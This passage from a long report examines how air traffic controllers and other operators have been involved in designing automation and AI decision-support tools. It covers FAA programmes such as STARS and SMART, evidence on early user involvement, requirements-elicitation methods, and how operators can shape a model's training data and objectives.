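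The US Department of Defense, the FAA's partner in the purchase, accepted STARS with only a few of the changes that the FAA's controllers and technicians had requested. This suggests that some of the changes were preferences, or mattered only in busy civilian airspace, but it could also mean that military controllers had less say. In both years, Mead argued that the FAA needed criteria for deciding which changes to make before the system entered service and which to leave for later, since no design would satisfy everyone. The FAA had had much the same problem with AAS, but this time it had to settle the disagreements while a contractor was working and a deadline was approaching.

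### Programmes where controllers took part throughout

The obvious comparison is the Display System Replacement (DSR), a $1 billion programme to give en-route centres new consoles and displays. In 1996, the FAA signed two agreements with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). The agreements made a controller in each region the contact for testing and evaluation, and required a scientific human factors evaluation of the interface. A working group that included these controllers settled disagreements. By March 1999, the FAA had delivered DSR to 17 of 20 centres and expected it to be operating at all 20 by May 2000, as scheduled.

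Users' suggestions led to a number of changes in DSR, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Research, Engineering, and Development* (1998), though users still expected to find more problems once the system was in service. Much of DSR's software came from AAS, which was an advantage unrelated to controllers. The programme that replaced the mainframe computers at the same centres was also on schedule and, according to Mead's 1999 testimony, did not involve intensive software development. The amount of new software may therefore explain as much of the difference between DSR and STARS as the treatment of controllers does.

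The Center TRACON Automation System (CTAS) is closer to the conflict tool because it offers controllers advice, on runways and landing order. Engineers, human factors specialists and controllers developed it together, and trials of prototypes with working controllers led to many design changes. *Human Factors Lessons Learned* reports that in a controlled test in 1996, CTAS raised aircraft operations by about 18 percent, from 102 to 120 an hour. The test is good evidence that the tool worked but weaker evidence about how to develop such a tool, because no version was built without controllers for comparison and the programme was chosen for the article as an example of success.

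Several people involved at the time credited early user involvement. In Nextgov's *Putting the controller in air traffic control* (2000), Randy Schwitz, executive vice president of the controllers' union NATCA, attributes three years of successful deployments to controllers trying out equipment before it went into production. According to AVweb's summary of its findings, GAO gave early stakeholder involvement and managers' technical expertise as reasons for the success of ASDE-X, an airport surveillance system. Schwitz had an interest in crediting controllers, and GAO's explanation doesn't separate the effects of the two causes. Still, so many people who watched these programmes closely are unlikely to be entirely wrong.

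A cockpit prototype test shows more directly what early trials can find. TCAS is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots how to manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. An early version included negative instructions such as "Don't Climb". In simulation, pilots responded inappropriately to these instructions half the time, for example by climbing, so the developers removed all the negative instructions. Asking pilots whether they understood "Don't Climb" would probably not have revealed the problem. The developers found it by watching how pilots responded, while the wording was still easy to change.

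### SMART: a current case with the main facts missing

In June 2026, the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area* (Shepardson, 2026). The FAA has used SMART in a limited mode around Washington since 21 September. The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict hours, days or even weeks ahead where demand will exceed capacity. The FAA planned to use it first to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather.

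SMART's first users are traffic planners, and the tool does not separate aircraft. General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026) quotes the FAA saying that its staff review every recommendation and that a control facility's local leadership can accept or decline a suggestion. The FAA later told the press that specialists send scheduling recommendations to its national command centre, which routes them to the facilities. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and said that controllers would always control the airspace.

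On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to stop using SMART until it had answered their questions. In the letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they asked:

- what consultations the FAA had held before deployment, including with NATCA, and what feedback it had received
- what notice it had given the unions representing affected employees, and when
- what training safety personnel had received
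- whether it had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, and whether it had waived or shortened any review to meet the launch date
- whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after local leaders have accepted it.

The last question matters most for the controllers' own work. SMART can affect controllers who never see its screen, because a schedule that a manager accepts in the morning helps determine how many aircraft enter a controller's sector in the afternoon. The FAA's assurance that people review every recommendation refers to staff and local leaders, and such review does not by itself give controllers a say.

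The lawmakers also wrote that "several sources" had told them frontline staff learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, and it concerns notice of the launch rather than consultation. The FAA might have consulted union representatives or a small group of controllers months earlier without telling other staff. The lawmakers' questions about consultation do not show that none took place, because they may not have known the answer when they asked.

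They asked for a reply by 19 October. According to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System Over Safety*, the FAA said in an emailed response to the press, reported on 13 October, that it was continuing to test SMART, train employees and assess the programme. As the magazine describes it, the response did not address consultation with the union. Neither a formal reply to the letter nor a statement from NATCA on its part in the design appears to be public. Representative Don Beyer signed the letter even though he had said a week earlier that a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

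According to the letter, the rollout began with a 90-day evaluation, which would end around 20 December 2026, before broader deployment. The FAA plans to expand SMART gradually to other parts of the country. If the evaluation finds that the tool should present its recommendations differently, the change will be harder to make as more facilities learn to work with it. Nobody can yet say whether earlier consultation would have made a difference.

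### The ratio of 1 to 60 to 100

People who argue for early human factors work often give a ratio for the cost of waiting. *Human factors integration in ATM change management* (2022), a position paper from EGHD, a European expert group on the human side of air traffic management, attributes one to EUROCONTROL. A problem that costs €1 to correct at the design stage might cost up to €60 during development and up to €100 after entry into service. But the same paper later quotes EUROCONTROL's 1999 report, *A Business Case for Human Factors Investment*, which gives different figures.

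| When the team makes the change | EGHD's summary | EUROCONTROL's 1999 figures, as EGHD quotes them |
|---|---|---|
| Design or definition | 1 | 1 |
| Development | up to 60 | 1.5 to 6 |
| After delivery to users | up to 100 | 60 to 100 |

It looks as if the summary took the lower end of the in-service range and applied it to development. This matters for the timing of consultation. If a change to the conflict tool would cost €10,000 while the team is still defining it, the 1999 figures put the same change at €15,000 to €60,000 during development and €600,000 to €1 million in service. The largest increase comes at delivery, so even a fairly late simulator trial could prevent most of the extra expense, provided the team still has the time and money to act on it. In the summary's version, most of the increase comes before the trial begins.

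The 1999 figures probably come from outside air traffic control. Roger Pressman's widely used textbook *Software Engineering* gives the same three steps and ranges to illustrate what it costs to change software at different times. EGHD applies the figures to human factors problems in particular, but the passage it quotes is about system changes in general and gives no data from control rooms.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, compared the effort needed to resolve issues soon after they arose with the effort needed in later phases, across 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Later fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort. This is much better evidence than a ratio of uncertain origin, and it makes a universal multiplier of 60 or 100 very hard to defend.

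But the study measured developers' effort, and its data came from teams using a disciplined method in which developers log their time and look for defects early. It does not show that late changes to a control room take little work. When a service provider changes the conflict tool after validation, programming may be a small part of the work, because the provider may also have to repeat the trial, revise the safety argument and retrain several hundred controllers. Also, many of the issues in such records are ordinary programming defects, which a developer can fix without reconsidering what the product is for.

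STARS fits both findings. Making the windows transparent would have been a small job even in late 1997, while reworking the entire way controllers interacted with the system cost more than $190 million. The cost of a late change seems to depend largely on how much of the rest of the system relies on the part being changed. A team building the conflict tool can adjust the colour of an advisory at almost any time, but if controllers object that the tool solves the wrong problem, the team needs to hear this before it selects the data and trains the model.

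EGHD members also contributed 11 case studies of changes in air traffic management, 7 of which had run into human performance problems during deployment. The group takes this as a sign that service providers give too little attention to human factors. But the members chose the cases from their own professional experience, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common such problems are. The group's most striking financial figure, a 108 percent immediate payback, comes from a human factors programme in Canada's defence department. That programme involved military projects and covered much more than the timing of consultation.

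### Reviews of user involvement and project success

The most useful summary of research on user involvement in ordinary information systems is by Bano and Zowghi (2015), *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*. They found 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 52 reported that involvement contributed to success, 12 reported a negative contribution and 23 were uncertain.

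About 60 percent of the studies were therefore positive. This count gives a small survey the same weight as a large one and does not measure how much difference involvement made. Bano and Zowghi conclude that involvement helps overall but can cause more problems than benefits if managers handle it badly, which would fairly describe AAS. They did not find enough empirical evidence to support the claim, made in previous studies, that the stage at which users take part affects the result. The review therefore gives moderate support for involving users but very little for involving them early.

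Much of this research is correlational and compares how involved users were with how well the projects turned out. A positive correlation could arise because involvement improves the product, or because a competent manager with a generous budget tends both to involve users and to deliver a good system. Success may also increase involvement, since users are more willing to give their time to a project that is going well. If researchers ask people about their involvement and the outcome after the project has ended, those who like the result may remember having had more influence than they did.

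The negative studies are just as hard to interpret. Managers may bring in users to rescue a project already in trouble, as the FAA did with STARS in 1997, and a survey could then record plenty of involvement alongside a poor result. Statistical controls can adjust only for factors that researchers measured, such as budget or project size.

Studies also define success differently. Many measure user satisfaction, which involvement might raise simply because people like being asked. In a control room, it also matters whether the operator notices a conflict in time, and *Human Factors Lessons Learned* warns that preference and performance do not always match. Users of an office system can usually work around a bad screen at their own pace, but a controller with two converging aircraft often cannot. Early involvement may therefore be worth more in a control room than in most of the projects these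 studies cover, though a correlation among office systems cannot show that either.

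## Requirements: turning operators' knowledge into what the system must do

A requirement helps operators only if somebody can later check whether the system meets it. SESAR 3 JU's *CODA D2.1* (2024) sets out the functional requirements for CODA, the digital assistant that Italian and German controllers tried out in late 2024 and early 2025. It gives each requirement an identifier, a status and a reason, and its rule is that requirements state what the system must do without prescribing how. Even so, almost any system could meet the requirement that the AI "shall personalise the solution considering the human operator". Another requirement is that the air traffic control system "shall aim to stay ahead of future cybersecurity challenges", and no test could show that it had failed. Such wording did little harm in an early research project, which set the cybersecurity entry aside as not applicable,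 but it could do far more harm in a supplier's contract.

Operators don't naturally describe what they need in testable statements. A controller is more likely to remember a difficult shift, or a tool that got in the way. To turn such memories into requirements, project teams can use observation, cognitive task analysis, scenario workshops and Wizard-of-Oz prototypes. It makes sense to use them in that order, because the earlier methods supply situations for the later ones.

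### Observation at the working position

An observer needs access to the control room, someone to explain what is happening, and a lot of time. Observation produces notes and transcripts about how the work is actually done.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report on an ethnography (a study of people in their normal surroundings) for Project Bluebird. They wanted to know how controllers come to trust the tools they already have. They observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulator sessions. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

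One controller described a tool that showed so many potential conflicts for a climbing aircraft that it could overload its user. At least half were never conflicts, and the skill was in picking out the real ones. Another controller thought a tool was right about 90 percent of the time, but had learned from being caught out to be careful in certain situations. Controllers share such experience with others on their watch, the group that works the same shift pattern, and different watches use the same equipment differently. Procter and Rouncefield describe controllers' trust in a tool as having "contours", meaning that controllers rely on it more in some situations than in others and keep adjusting when they do so.

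The study concludes that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable, as long as controllers can recognise when to rely on it. This suggests requiring that the conflict tool's mistakes follow a pattern controllers can learn. For example, the tool might have to mark every prediction that uses a flight plan the pilot has already departed from. The study does not discuss updates, but if the team retrains the model every month, its weak spots may change, and the controllers' experience could then mislead them.

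However, the same observations could support the simpler requirement of producing fewer false alerts. A controller who routinely dismisses half the alerts may one day dismiss a real one. Procter and Rouncefield did not count how often controllers ignored an alert or record what happened next, so we cannot tell from the study which requirement matters more. They point out that air traffic control is safe despite its imperfect tools, but this does not show that every workaround is safe.

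Ethnographers have long had trouble turning descriptions of work into designs. Researchers first used ethnography to study UK control rooms in the early 1990s, when controllers worked mainly with radar and paper flight strips, and one of their papers was titled *Faltering from Ethnography to Design*. Observers also see only existing tools and what happens during their visits, which may not include a storm or a radar failure.

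### Cognitive task analysis

Asking operators to explain their decisions can fill part of this gap. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what an expert notices, expects and weighs up. A researcher might replay a recording of a difficult hour, stop it at each decision and ask the controller what they had seen, what they thought would happen next and what else they had considered. Operators can also think aloud as they work. These methods give the team a list of decisions, with the information needed and the time available for each.

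Asking controllers to talk through their decisions works less well when a skill has become automatic. They may then give a tidy reason that played no part in the decision. Talking also takes attention away from the work, so it is safer to do this during a replay or a quiet period than in busy live traffic.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, used think-aloud methods in two sessions at TenneT, the grid company that uses GridOptions. Senior and regional operators explained how they deal with congestion, meaning overloaded parts of the grid. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Time runs out as an overload approaches, but the forecast also gets better, so operators need different help at different times:

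| Timeframe | What the operator faces | What the operator needs from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | A definite overload and very little time | One plan that works, quickly |
| Later the same day | A fairly reliable forecast and time to compare | A series of plans to adopt in steps as conditions change |
| Day ahead | Forecasts that disagree about where the overload will be | Groups of plans for different forecasts, with no commitment yet |

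The researchers then worked out how the operator and the AI might share each job. They placed every perception, decision and action on a timeline and at one of six levels, from the physical equipment to the overall picture of the situation. In their real-time example, part of the grid has failed. The operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes, the AI calculates the options, and the operator chooses one. In the day-ahead example, the operator has the AI test plans made for one weather forecast against another, finds a plan that suits both, and decides to wait.

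A requirement that the tool "shall recommend the best plan" would therefore suit only the real-time case. A team could easily miss this useful result by asking operators in general terms what they want. But the paper does not report how many operators took part, and two of its three authors work for TenneT. The sessions support the differences between timeframes, but the detailed ways of working together and the screen design that combines all three timeframes are the researchers' proposals, which operators have yet to test.

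### Scenario workshops

In a scenario workshop, the team presents concrete situations and sketches, and operators discuss what they would do and what they would accept. CODA used this method after Marsman, Lingam and colleagues had produced 14 strategies for adapting the assistance and 15 guidelines for the display. They drew these from the literature and interviews with operational experts, before the project made any mock-ups.

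*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. A total of eight en-route controllers took part, all ENAC instructors with more than 15 years of experience. CODA had therefore involved controllers before its trials with Italian and German controllers.

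The first workshop, in November 2023, lasted three hours and involved four of the experts and three student controllers. The facilitators asked first about current tasks and difficulties, to avoid assuming that AI was the answer. They then asked where help would be unsafe or disruptive, and what controllers would need to know before handing anything over. Two experts and two engineering students reviewed an early prototype in July 2024, and two experts reviewed the final one that October. Each review lasted two hours.

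CODA is meant to take over only routine tasks, such as preparing a change of transponder code, the number by which radar identifies an aircraft. It has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In the third, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a few seconds to veto this. The workshops set limits on all of these arrangements:

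| Subject | What the controllers said | What the team wrote as a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Only routine tasks are suitable, but whether a task is routine depends on the traffic | Consider the situation as well as the type of task |
| Handover | Five seconds for a veto is much too short; 10 would be better and 15 better still | A longer or adjustable veto period, and the option to take a task back until CODA starts it |
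| Look-ahead | The display should cover five to six minutes, and three becomes uncomfortable | A preview of mode changes several minutes ahead |
| Explanations | A short alert is enough if more detail is available on request | Brief reasons at the moment of handover, with the rest on demand |

A fixed list of permitted tasks is not enough to decide what to delegate to CODA, because the suitability of a task depends on the situation. A speed change may be suitable if it only smooths the flow of traffic, but not if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. A controller may also be delaying a routine instruction on purpose, perhaps while waiting for a pilot's reply, and the software would detect only an unfinished task.

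The right-hand column is less precise than the middle one. A six-second veto would count as "longer" and a two-minute preview as "several minutes", even though the controllers had just called three minutes uncomfortable. But copying the controllers' numbers straight into a contract would not have been safe. They came from the last workshop, which had two expert participants, and nobody measured how long a busy controller takes to notice a notification and cancel it. A longer veto period also delays the help, and the delay matters most when the controller is overloaded. A simulator test could measure cancellation times in heavy traffic, and the team could then choose a period that covers nearly all of them.

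Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and perhaps unusually open to automation. They present the results as requirements and do not claim that the design improves performance. But their way of choosing between comments is worth copying. They considered how often a point came up, how much it mattered for safety and whether they could build it, and a single comment was enough if it exposed a dangerous ambiguity. This would have helped with the shifting preferences that troubled the FAA's Advanced Automation System. Its weakness is the feasibility criterion, which developers can use to drop whatever is difficult.

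Written requirements can also fall behind as a project continues. The last edition of *CODA D2.1* is from 27 May 2024, two months before controllers reviewed the first prototype. The most specific limits in the table above came in October, about a month before the first trials.

### Wizard-of-Oz prototypes

Workshop participants have to imagine how they would react to a tool, but a Wizard-of-Oz prototype lets them try it before it is built. A hidden person, the wizard, controls what appears on the screen, and the operator responds as if a machine were controlling it. The team needs a scenario, a simple interface and rules for the wizard. The sessions give the team a record of what operators did as well as what they said afterwards.

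The WIZARD project, run by NATS and the University of York, tried this for tools that make air traffic control decisions. According to the University of York's *Wizard of Oz prototyping for automated decision-making tools in air traffic control*, the team began by interviewing controllers about their work and turned the findings into user requirements. Workshops then explored situations users of the tool might face. The team built its first prototypes from materials such as cardboard and whiteboards, and asked for comments throughout. Finally, controllers and others tried two interactive digital prototypes, with a person (the "wizard") simulating the automation.

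The University of York's *Considering human/machine interaction*, the team's guidance for other projects, reports that controllers needed a clear division of responsibilities so they could concentrate on their own part of the work. They wanted to understand the tool's decisions, but too much information at the wrong moment could distract them, and some of the tool's actions might not need reporting. This agrees with what the Toulouse controllers said about explanations. Although the team had explained the method at the start, many participants forgot about the wizard or believed the automation was real, so the guidance recommends explaining the method again afterwards.

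Iacovides and Heeramun (2024), in *Using WIZARD of Oz prototyping to explore the safe automated-decision making tools*, conclude that the method is feasible in air traffic control and that a small team can build such prototypes quickly and cheaply. They also suggest using the prototypes to look for hazards early. However, they led the project themselves, and they report neither participant numbers nor a comparison with another method. Their evidence supports feasibility but does not show that the method produces better requirements. In the University of York's *Following the yellow brick road to safer human-machine collaboration in airspace management*, Heeramun adds that NATS was preparing a playbook so that others could use the techniques.

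It matters that participants believe the advice comes from a machine. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), 14 controllers took part in real-time simulations and, in questionnaires, viewed a human source of advice more favourably than automation. If participants can see that a human "wizard" is producing the advice, the tool could therefore seem more acceptable than it will be.

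The more serious weakness is that a person makes different mistakes from a trained model. A wizard who is an experienced controller would leave out the spurious conflicts that Procter and Rouncefield heard about, so participants would be trying a better tool than they will eventually get. Scripting the errors can reduce this problem. For the conflict tool, the team could prepare an hour of simulated traffic with known conflicts, add some false alerts, and have the wizard send each advisory at a set time. Controllers could then compare four-, six- and eight-minute warnings before anyone trains a model. The team would still not know whether a real model could give eight minutes' warning reliably.

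### A checklist of 165 requirements

Operators may not mention something because it has never gone wrong, or because nobody asked. A checklist can help catch such omissions. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, compiled one from human factors research, existing design requirements, European regulators' guidance and the EU's AI Act. Of its 165 requirements, 51 overlap with guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator. Most are questions that a design team answers with "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", along with a justification.

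| Area | Number | What it covers, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether users' opinions help shape the concept |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether the person can reject a task that the AI assigns |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether information arrives in time for the person to weigh it |
| Communication | 21 | Whether users know the limits of the AI's language abilities |
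| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people are there to recover from an AI failure |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Whether users can check the true state of the system without the AI |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training needs |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

(The published counts for the separate areas add up to 167, two more than the stated total.)

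Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan applied the list to three prototypes from HAIKU, an EU research project, typically spending a full day with each design team. One was a cockpit assistant that directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments. The review of this assistant raised 27 issues for the team to consider. These issues led to refinements, such as a clearer display of whether the assistant was on, and to questions for the next simulation, including whether the assistant's signals might interfere with other alarms in an emergency.

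Another prototype helps airline pilots choose an alternative airport, and the third advises a tower controller on changes to the order of landings and take-offs. The tower assistant makes a change automatically if the controller does nothing. It gives one line of explanation, which controllers usually found sufficient in the short time they had to decide. According to the review, controllers could not change the tower assistant's parameters to explore other options, whereas pilots could change the airport assistant's priorities.

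Kirwan reports that all the teams found the exercise useful, and the 27 issues suggest that it can uncover problems in a design that pilots have already tried. But the exercise was not compared with an ordinary design review, so some of those issues might have come up anyway. Some of the answers are also weak evidence about real operations. For example, the recorded answer to whether users would trust the AI too much was that pilots and controllers had not done so, "knowing they were prototypes". They may become less careful once the tool has worked well for a year.

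The teams could not yet answer many of the questions on training and organisational readiness, but Kirwan advises thinking about staffing early because it can be a "deal-breaker". The list gives a team questions, but people who know the job still have to answer them. For example, one question is whether information arrives in time, but no list that covers both cockpits and control towers could give the number of minutes.

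### From "speaks up too late" to a requirement

Suppose a controller tries a prototype of the conflict tool and says it "speaks up too late". The team should find out what the controller means by "too late". The controller may have already solved the conflict, in which case an earlier advisory might help or might be a nuisance. The advisory may have appeared in time, but in a corner of the screen where the controller was not looking. Or it may have left too little time for a gentle solution.

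The team replays the traffic and finds that the advisory appeared three minutes before the two aircraft would have been closest. The controller says that two more minutes would have allowed a small turn instead of a large one. The team can check this with some arithmetic.

The aircraft are flying at 480 knots on nearly opposite tracks and would pass 3 nautical miles apart. The controller wants 7 miles, which is the minimum of 5 plus a margin of 2, so one aircraft has to move 4 miles sideways. A ten-degree turn moves it about 1.4 miles sideways a minute, so the move takes about 3 minutes. The team allows another 90 seconds for a busy controller to notice the advisory and check it, and 30 seconds for the pilot to repeat the instruction and start turning, which brings the total to about 5 minutes.

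With only 3 minutes' warning, those same 2 minutes of preparation leave 1 minute for the turn. The aircraft flies 8 miles in that minute and has to move 4 miles sideways, so the angle must have a sine of 4/8, which means a turn of 30 degrees. The controller was right, and the team can now write:

> With 12 to 18 aircraft in the sector, the tool shall display an advisory at least 5 minutes before closest approach in at least 95 percent of conflicts between aircraft in level flight on their cleared routes.

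The requirement specifies traffic conditions because the 90-second figure applies to a busy controller. In quiet traffic, 20 seconds might be enough, so a supplier who tested the tool only then would learn little. The requirement covers only level flight on cleared routes because a conflict can also arise suddenly, for example when a pilot turns to avoid a storm. The tool cannot give five minutes' warning of a conflict that began two minutes ago. Such cases need a separate requirement, perhaps that the advisory appears within ten seconds of the turn.

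On its own, the requirement would also encourage a bad design, because a tool that flagged nearly every pair of aircraft would easily meet it. The team therefore needs a second limit, for example that no more than one advisory in ten concerns aircraft that would have passed safely without action. EUROCONTROL's specification for short-term conflict alert, an existing last-minute warning system, similarly separates requirements for alerting performance from those for warning time.

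Testing is difficult because controllers prevented almost all the conflicts in the recordings. The team has to take recordings it did not use for training, remove the instruction that resolved each conflict, and simulate what the aircraft would have done next. If it prepares 200 conflicts this way, accepting 10 late advisories would match the required 95 percent exactly, but a slightly worse tool could then pass by luck. If the team accepts no more than 4, a tool whose true on-time rate is only 95 percent has less than a 3 percent chance of passing.

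This test checks the tool but not the 90-second figure, which was a guess. To check that figure, the team needs to measure the time from each advisory to the instruction while several controllers work simulated traffic with 12 to 18 aircraft. If the controllers need 150 seconds, the threshold rises to 6 minutes. Some may want advisories earlier than others, and the model's designers will need to decide whether the tool should adapt to individuals. The team should record the original complaint and the calculation next to the requirement. Otherwise, an engineer who finds five minutes difficult to achieve may reduce it to four without knowing what depends on it.

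### Do operators specify yesterday's job?

The developers' complaint that users ask for what they already know applies to these methods too. Observers watch operators use current tools, task analysts examine current decisions, and even the five-minute threshold is based on a controller personally checking each conflict. If AI is going to change the job, requirements drawn from today's operators might preserve tasks it was supposed to remove.

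One approach is to ask operators about future situations rather than which features they want. CODA held two workshops with controllers and equipment manufacturers to discuss the advantages, drawbacks and conditions of several imagined futures. In one, AI does most of the routine control, while controllers plan, monitor and step in for exceptions. According to SESAR 3 JU, the concerns about this future included the loss of manual skills and the possibility that AI might allow so much traffic into a sector that people could not cope if the AI failed.

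A team could turn the second concern into a requirement that traffic must never exceed what the controllers on duty can handle without the AI. This leaves the designers free to decide how to meet it and does not assume that controllers will work as they did before the AI. The team can test it by switching off the AI in a simulator at maximum traffic. The requirement could conflict with the business case for a tool meant to let each controller handle more aircraft, which is a good reason to discuss it before anyone signs a contract.

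Future scenarios can mislead because whoever writes them chooses what to take for granted. If the writer assumes that AI does the routine work, participants will discuss what that AI should be like and may never say that they would prefer a better way to phone the next sector. The first Toulouse workshop avoided this by starting with current difficulties. A project needs both approaches, because current difficulties show where controllers need help, and future scenarios show what must stay true if that help changes their job.

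It is also hard to tell how much the controllers contributed to CODA's picture of the future, because the document combines the workshop results with published research and the project partners' own knowledge. Controllers who say they would monitor an automated sector attentively may also be wrong. A Wizard-of-Oz session can partly check this, but the boredom that follows months of quiet shifts is difficult to reproduce in an afternoon session.

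Some knowledge of today's job will still apply. In the five-minute requirement, the three minutes for the turn depend on the aircraft's speed and the angle, which AI does not change. The other 90 seconds depend on how busy the controller is and how closely they have been following the traffic. If the service provider later has one controller do the work of two, the team will have to measure that time again.

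## Building the model: operators' part in data, goals and advice

A requirement such as five minutes' warning does not specify what the advisory should propose. In a conventional program, a controller who dislikes the proposals can ask an engineer for a different rule. A machine-learning team instead chooses recordings, labels them (for example, by marking which instructions solved a conflict) and defines a quantity for the training to maximise or minimise. These choices largely determine the model's behaviour. If the advice is poor because the recordings contain no storms, or because the goal includes only fuel use, a clearer display will not improve it. Controllers who are not consulted until the display is designed are therefore too late to influence much of what they care about.

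Project Bluebird's two agents show that a display can do little to fix problems in the underlying model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of routes. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched both agents handle simulated traffic. The screen marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account and, for Falcon, the planned routes.

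The display helped controllers to find faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the second was only 12 knots faster and gained just one nautical mile every five minutes. Hawk also kept another aircraft on assigned headings when a competent controller would have let it resume its own route. Controllers became more negative as an agent repeated a mistake, and they did not trust safe, understandable behaviour that fell below their professional standards. These findings are preliminary, and neither agent is a trained model. Engineers can correct Hawk by editing a rule, more easily than they could correct a neural network.

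### Typical traffic and useful labels

If the team building the conflict tool has a year of recordings, controllers can point out the days with a radar fault, a military exercise or a strike in a neighbouring country. Removing all these days would also remove the times when controllers most need help, so it is better to ask controllers which situations the data must include than which days were normal.

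Controllers can also tell when an error in the data matters. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, replayed trainees' exercises in Bluebird's simulator, where the aircraft followed slightly different paths from the originals. Instructors suggested tolerances of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, below which errors were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. More than 92 percent of the aircraft in each exercise stayed within these limits, and the team checked the others by hand.

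Labelling the data is difficult because a recorded instruction does not include the reason for it. A left turn may have prevented a conflict, avoided a storm or lined the aircraft up for the next sector. If the software labels every turn near another aircraft as the solution to a conflict, the model will learn some solutions to conflicts that did not exist. Controllers can correct a sample of the labels while watching a replay, but this takes days that few service providers can spare.

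The labels also limit what a model can propose. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes a model from the MAHALO project that sorted controllers' solutions into 16 ranges of heading change, up to 45 degrees left or right. The model could not propose a change of level, although controllers in the trial could choose one. This simplification was reasonable for an experiment, but in a working tool, redesigning the screen would not have added the missing option.

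### How a weight reverses the ranking

The team also has to define a good solution. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, give each route a score that combines its delay with its closest approach to other aircraft. A lower score is better:

score = w × (delay ÷ maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (minimum separation ÷ actual separation)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of delay. Suppose the maximum delay is 300 seconds, the minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, and the conflict tool has found two legal solutions:

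| | Gentle turn: 30 seconds' delay, 6 miles apart | Wide turn: 120 seconds' delay, 10 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| Delay part | 30 ÷ 300 = 0.10 | 120 ÷ 300 = 0.40 |
| Separation part | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 |
| Score with w = 0.6 | **0.39** | 0.44 |
| Score with w = 0.4 | 0.54 | **0.46** |

The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.53. The team can show controllers the two routes and ask which they would use, since it would be pointless to ask whether they prefer 0.5 or 0.6. A series of such choices narrows down the weight. Some answers may also show that the formula is missing a factor, for example if a controller rejects the wide turn because it enters a neighbour's sector. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that the parameters a team chooses can make a solution optimal in the abstract but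 less so in a particular operational situation.

The same weight on separation may not suit both light and heavy traffic. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, raising this weight from 0 to 0.8 increased the average delay from 5 to 23 seconds with two aircraft, and from 13 to 74 seconds with 20. The average separation rose by about 7 miles with two aircraft but only 2 with 20. This average includes pairs that never come near each other, so it does not show how much the closest pairs gained. Still, a weight that controllers choose in quiet traffic could cause long delays in a busy sector.

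The algorithm is based on displays that show controllers which actions are safe and leave the choice to them. The Maastricht centre introduced one such display, LORD, in 2024. Starting from an aircraft's position, the algorithm rules out turning points that would cause too much delay, require too sharp a turn or lead through a conflict. It also excludes points less than 10 miles away, a limit the researchers set after talking to controllers. Controllers would recognise each of these reasons for ruling out a point. The algorithm then searches the remaining points and repeats the process from each new position until it reaches the exit.

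In a simulated Dutch sector with 20 aircraft, the fastest version took about 3 milliseconds per aircraft. It found conflict-free routes for 99 percent of them when allowed up to five turning points, and for 91 percent when allowed only one. A slower version that includes the weighted score took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller to change the weight and see a new route at once. The goal remains adjustable because the algorithm calculates each route afresh, whereas a model trained by trial and error to achieve a fixed goal would normally need retraining. The simulations assumed constant speeds and known paths, and no controllers have yet tested the algorithm.

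### Advice that is legal but unacceptable

Good controlling takes more than keeping aircraft 5 miles apart. During a year of workshops, controllers and instructors helped decide which parts of the basic course at NATS's training college should apply to a machine. Carvell and colleagues then tested Hawk and Falcon on exercises from the course, and the college's instructors marked them. In January 2025, Falcon kept the minimum separation in every exercise, but the assessor still graded its safety unsatisfactory because it had not "ensured" safety in several situations. The course teaches trainees to give instructions that would remain safe even if they gave no further ones.

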